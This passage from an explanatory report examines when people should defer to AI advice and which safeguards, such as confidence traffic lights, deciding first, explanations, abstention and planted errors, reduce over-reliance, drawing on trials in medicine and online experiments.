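Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively on days without the software, then recover the habit once it is gone for good. The measures also differed. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding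 them. It was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill.

A temporary loss of skill would still matter to a reviewer, who works with the model every day. It would matter less if the hospital let the model decide alone, but someone would still need the skill to take over when the model failed and to judge whether an update had made it worse. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose periodically measuring how well people perform with the AI switched off. A hospital that did this would at least know whether its doctors could still catch errors.

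### Deciding task by task

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned what Qazi's trial had measured, want to decide task by task whether to defer to a model, and they sort tasks into four zones. Sorting tasks this way requires evidence about both the model and the people who would check it. Deferring to a model can be right for one task and reviewing its output right for another, even when the model is equally accurate on both, as the AI was on hotel reviews and birds.

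For some tasks, there is already evidence for letting software decide. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that checks people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives a result without a specialist reviewing it. In a trial of 900 people, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance. It still misses about one case in eight, so whether to use it depends on the alternative. It is clearly worth using for a patient who would otherwise have no eye examination.

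Hospitals can also defer to a model for only part of a task. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram, and one radiologist instead of two read most of those with lower scores. The trial covered 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with this system and 5.0 with the usual two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower with the system. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, a reassuring sign that the single readers did not miss more cancers. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

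Rajpurkar proposes going further by having the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. In an invented example, a model is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays and wrong about 1% of them, but wrong about 25% of the other 300. Alone, it would make 82 errors. If doctors read those 300 without its help and were wrong about 15%, the total would fall to 52.

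This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which varies by model and task. Nobody would look at its seven confident errors, and doctors who never read an easy X-ray might gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. There is also little direct evidence for dividing work this way. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

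Before it decides to defer to a model, a hospital can measure how often the model is wrong, how often its own doctors catch those errors, and how often they override the model. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain knows none of these figures, and a published test score won't include them. The sensible choice for that person depends largely on what other help is available. If the nearest doctor is two days away, following a fairly good model may be better than guessing, but if an emergency line will answer within a minute, it makes little sense to rely on the model.

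## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

A hospital that decides not to defer to a model needs its doctors to reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. A safeguard that only makes people suspicious of the model will reduce over-reliance, but it may increase under-reliance by as much and leave decisions no better.

### Warnings and traffic lights

The easiest safeguard to add is a permanent notice that the model makes mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with highlighting the most uncertain words in the model's output and with giving hints instead of an answer. The 400 participants answered two questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again.

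All three measures tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the notice improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Hints helped people stick to their own right answers, but took much longer to work through.

The notice was new to these participants, who saw it on only four questions. A regular user sees the same words under every answer and can't tell from them which answers to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial in *Medical Education* that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

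A signal that varies from one answer to the next could direct attention better. Qazi and colleagues tested one in the follow-up to their trial of planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Everyone had the same cases and advice, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light.

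The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. However, the interval is wide, and a benefit at its lower end would be very small. The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure would have been enough without the traffic light.

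A physician can read the light at a glance. Three language models each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average rating determines the color. When Qazi and colleagues registered the trial, they specified that the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and turn the light red.

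### What if the checking models make the same mistake?

A physician could start to treat the light as an oracle, reading the red cases carefully and accepting the rest without looking for errors. Suppose the advice is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the light turns red for 80 of those 100, the physician could catch up to 80 errors. If the checking models shared many of the adviser's mistakes, the light might turn red for only 40, and the physician would miss the other 60 however carefully they read the red cases. A physician without the light who checked every case and caught half the errors would miss only 50.

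Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Using the best model from each of three companies therefore gives checks that are less independent than they seem.

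*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote still beat most individual models, so polling several can help someone who doesn't know which is best. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

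The traffic light may also have flagged errors more easily in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers deliberately put the errors into the advice, and a checking model may rate such an error low simply because it would not have made it. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three checking models, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as ChatGPT, so it would be rating mistakes it was likely to make itself.

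Disagreement between the models is still a good reason to recheck the advice. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right. A hospital could measure how weak by having doctors review a random sample of the green cases without seeing the advice. Comparing the advice with a guideline or a laboratory result would also avoid the problem, because neither comes from a language model.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

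A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions.

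Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants either had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
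| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, a drop that cancelled most of the gain. Forcing would therefore be more useful where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

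The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on the AI's wrong suggestions with designs they liked and trusted more. A developer that chose designs by user satisfaction might well drop the safeguard.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit also varied with how much participants said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both those who enjoy it and those who don't to spot the right ingredient to remove. Only participants who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. People least inclined to check an answer may therefore gain least from a prompt to do so.

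### Should the doctor or the model go first?

Anchoring is a reason to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing the model's analysis first with seeing it second, using 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw its analysis before writing their own, while others wrote theirs first and could then revise it. In both groups, the program could also produce a table showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

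Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before doing their own and 82% when they saw it afterward. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing it. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

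This is compatible with the case for deciding first. GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually benefited. The researchers planted no errors, and a physician who copied everything would have scored well. Moving towards a less accurate model's answers could do harm. Even in this study, physicians who had answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after seeing the AI's analysis, though they did better in 36%.

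The physicians' answers also anchored the AI's. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the program along with the case, and the program was instructed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The physicians may have taken some of this agreement as independent confirmation.

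A developer can prevent the model from copying the physician by having the software send it only the case, then compare the two analyses once both are complete. The physician would still decide first. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### When do explanations help?

Explaining a model's answers may not help users catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not increase the benefit.

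Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the way out of a maze while an AI suggested an exit. When the maze was hard, they relied less on wrong suggestions if they also saw an explanation of the route.

The two results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but checking a marked route takes seconds, because a wrong route runs into a wall. An argument for the wrong answer to an LSAT question has no such obvious flaw, and finding one may take as much reasoning as answering the question. The reader then has little to judge by except that the AI gave a reason, which makes it look competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong suggestions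 when they could earn more by being right. *Is That Clear?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that over-reliance can fall when people have more reason to verify an answer.

People can fail to check an AI's output even when checking is easy. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized in the picture, but not the one it had missed. Participants could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the picture, but most of those who were shown the suggestion right away still followed it.

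A legal research tool could apply this by quoting the sentence it relies on and linking to that page of the judgment. A lawyer can compare the two in a minute. A fluent paragraph about why the case is relevant would give the lawyer more to read and nothing to check it against. For a diagnosis, the most useful explanation might be the finding that would rule it out, since a doctor can check the patient for it.

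### Answers that leave the decision open

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 questions it is least confident about, and these include 60 of the errors, its error rate on the rest falls from 10% to 5% (40 of 800). But if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, those 200 will include only about 20 of the errors, so its error rate on the rest will stay at about 10% and 200 questions will go unanswered.

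What people see when a model abstains also affects how well they do the task themselves. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues had people look for animals in wildlife-camera photographs that an AI had passed to them as difficult. People did better when they knew the AI had deferred to them but did not see its guess. A hospital program that writes "uncertain, possibly pneumonia" may therefore lose some of the benefit of abstaining, because the doctor can anchor on the guess.

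Abstention creates problems beyond the missing answers. Users may assume that a model that sometimes declines is right whenever it does answer, or ask another chatbot that always answers. Someone also has to handle the cases the model declines, which will be harder than average.

When users ask about their own lives, a chatbot can take the non-oracle roles that Cheng and colleagues describe and help them decide instead of giving a verdict. If someone asks whether to leave a job, it might ask about their savings and prospects and give the strongest reasons on each side. This preserves some of the value of consulting a real oracle, whose ambiguous answer people had to interpret for themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already wanted.

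Some indirect evidence supports this approach. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which questions that prompted users to reason about a model's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. The hints that Bo and colleagues tested also made people rely more on their own judgment when it was right. Neither study shows that people make better decisions about their lives, which would be hard to measure.

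Users may not welcome a chatbot that lists considerations instead of making the judgment for them. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which people sometimes rated exchanges higher when the chatbot took over their judgment, such as by writing a sensitive personal message for them word for word. A balanced list can also steer people by its order or by what it leaves out. And a chatbot should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, not give them a list of considerations.

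### Training, accountability and planted errors

Training is the easiest safeguard for organizations to introduce, but the physicians misled in Qazi's first trial had been trained. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) describes their course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which prompting doctors when they made a decision worked better than teaching them about bias beforehand.

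People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from a lecture. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though still not all of it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical students that similarly adds practice with a chatbot to a lecture on its limitations.

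Telling people that they are responsible is easy, but the mixed results from flight simulations suggest that this alone may not change much. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain to a well-informed person, whose own view they don't know, how they reached a decision.

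A bank could ask loan officers to explain a random sample of their decisions, including ones where they agreed with the model. If managers ask for a justification only when an officer overrides the model, agreeing becomes the safest choice, and accountability increases over-reliance. Explaining and reviewing decisions takes staff time, and some officers may start writing explanations to protect themselves.

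Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many mistakes they catch. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Wolfe's volunteers missed far more tools when tools were rare, and planting errors addresses this problem by making errors more common. If a model is wrong in one case in 100, planting errors in four others gives its reviewers five times as many to find.

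Even if planting images of weapons in X-rays works with airport screeners, planting errors in a language model's answers might not work with reviewers, because screeners are looking for weapons rather than judging a machine's advice. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct answers. And the organization has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. A law firm could do this fairly safely by adding an invented citation to a draft and blocking the filing until someone finds it, but a hospital would take a much greater risk by planting an error in a real patient's drug dose.

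Studying the errors that people miss can also show which habits to change. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model into which researchers had inserted misinformation. Those who over-relied on the model more tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip understanding the task first. Some people hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

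### What developers can test and what they can't

Developers can build several of these safeguards and test them before release in a trial with planted errors. Whether people keep using them properly depends on their organization.

| Safeguard | What the developer can build and test | What only the organization can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals | Measure how often the signal misses the model's own errors, as well as planted ones | Review a sample of the answers marked as safe |
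| Deciding first | Hide the model's answer until the user has entered one | Allow time for it, and notice if staff enter anything just to see the answer |
| Explanations | Show evidence that users can check quickly | Give staff access to the records or judgments cited |
| Abstention | Set the threshold, and measure the errors that remain | Provide someone to handle the unanswered cases |
| Open answers | Test whether people can use the material to decide | Say which decisions staff must make themselves |
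| Training, accountability, planted errors | Supply examples of the model's typical mistakes | Run them, and act on the results |

None of the trials of AI advice in this section took place in live work. The physicians in the trials by Qazi and Everett read written cases, and most of the other participants were members of the public doing puzzles or similar tasks online. The registered plan for the traffic-light trial allowed physicians about 75 minutes for six cases, with no patients waiting. A 30-second delay is easy to tolerate in an experiment, but a doctor who consulted a model about 40 patients a day would spend 20 minutes waiting. Staff who are short of time may look for ways around the delay or use an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

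A hospital could test a safeguard in live work by randomly choosing which wards get it. Independent doctors could review a random sample of cases on every ward to find the model's real errors, so the hospital would not need to plant errors in patients' care. The doctors could then count how many of those errors staff had caught and how many of the model's correct answers staff had overridden. The test would need to run for months to show whether staff still looked at the traffic light once it was no longer new.
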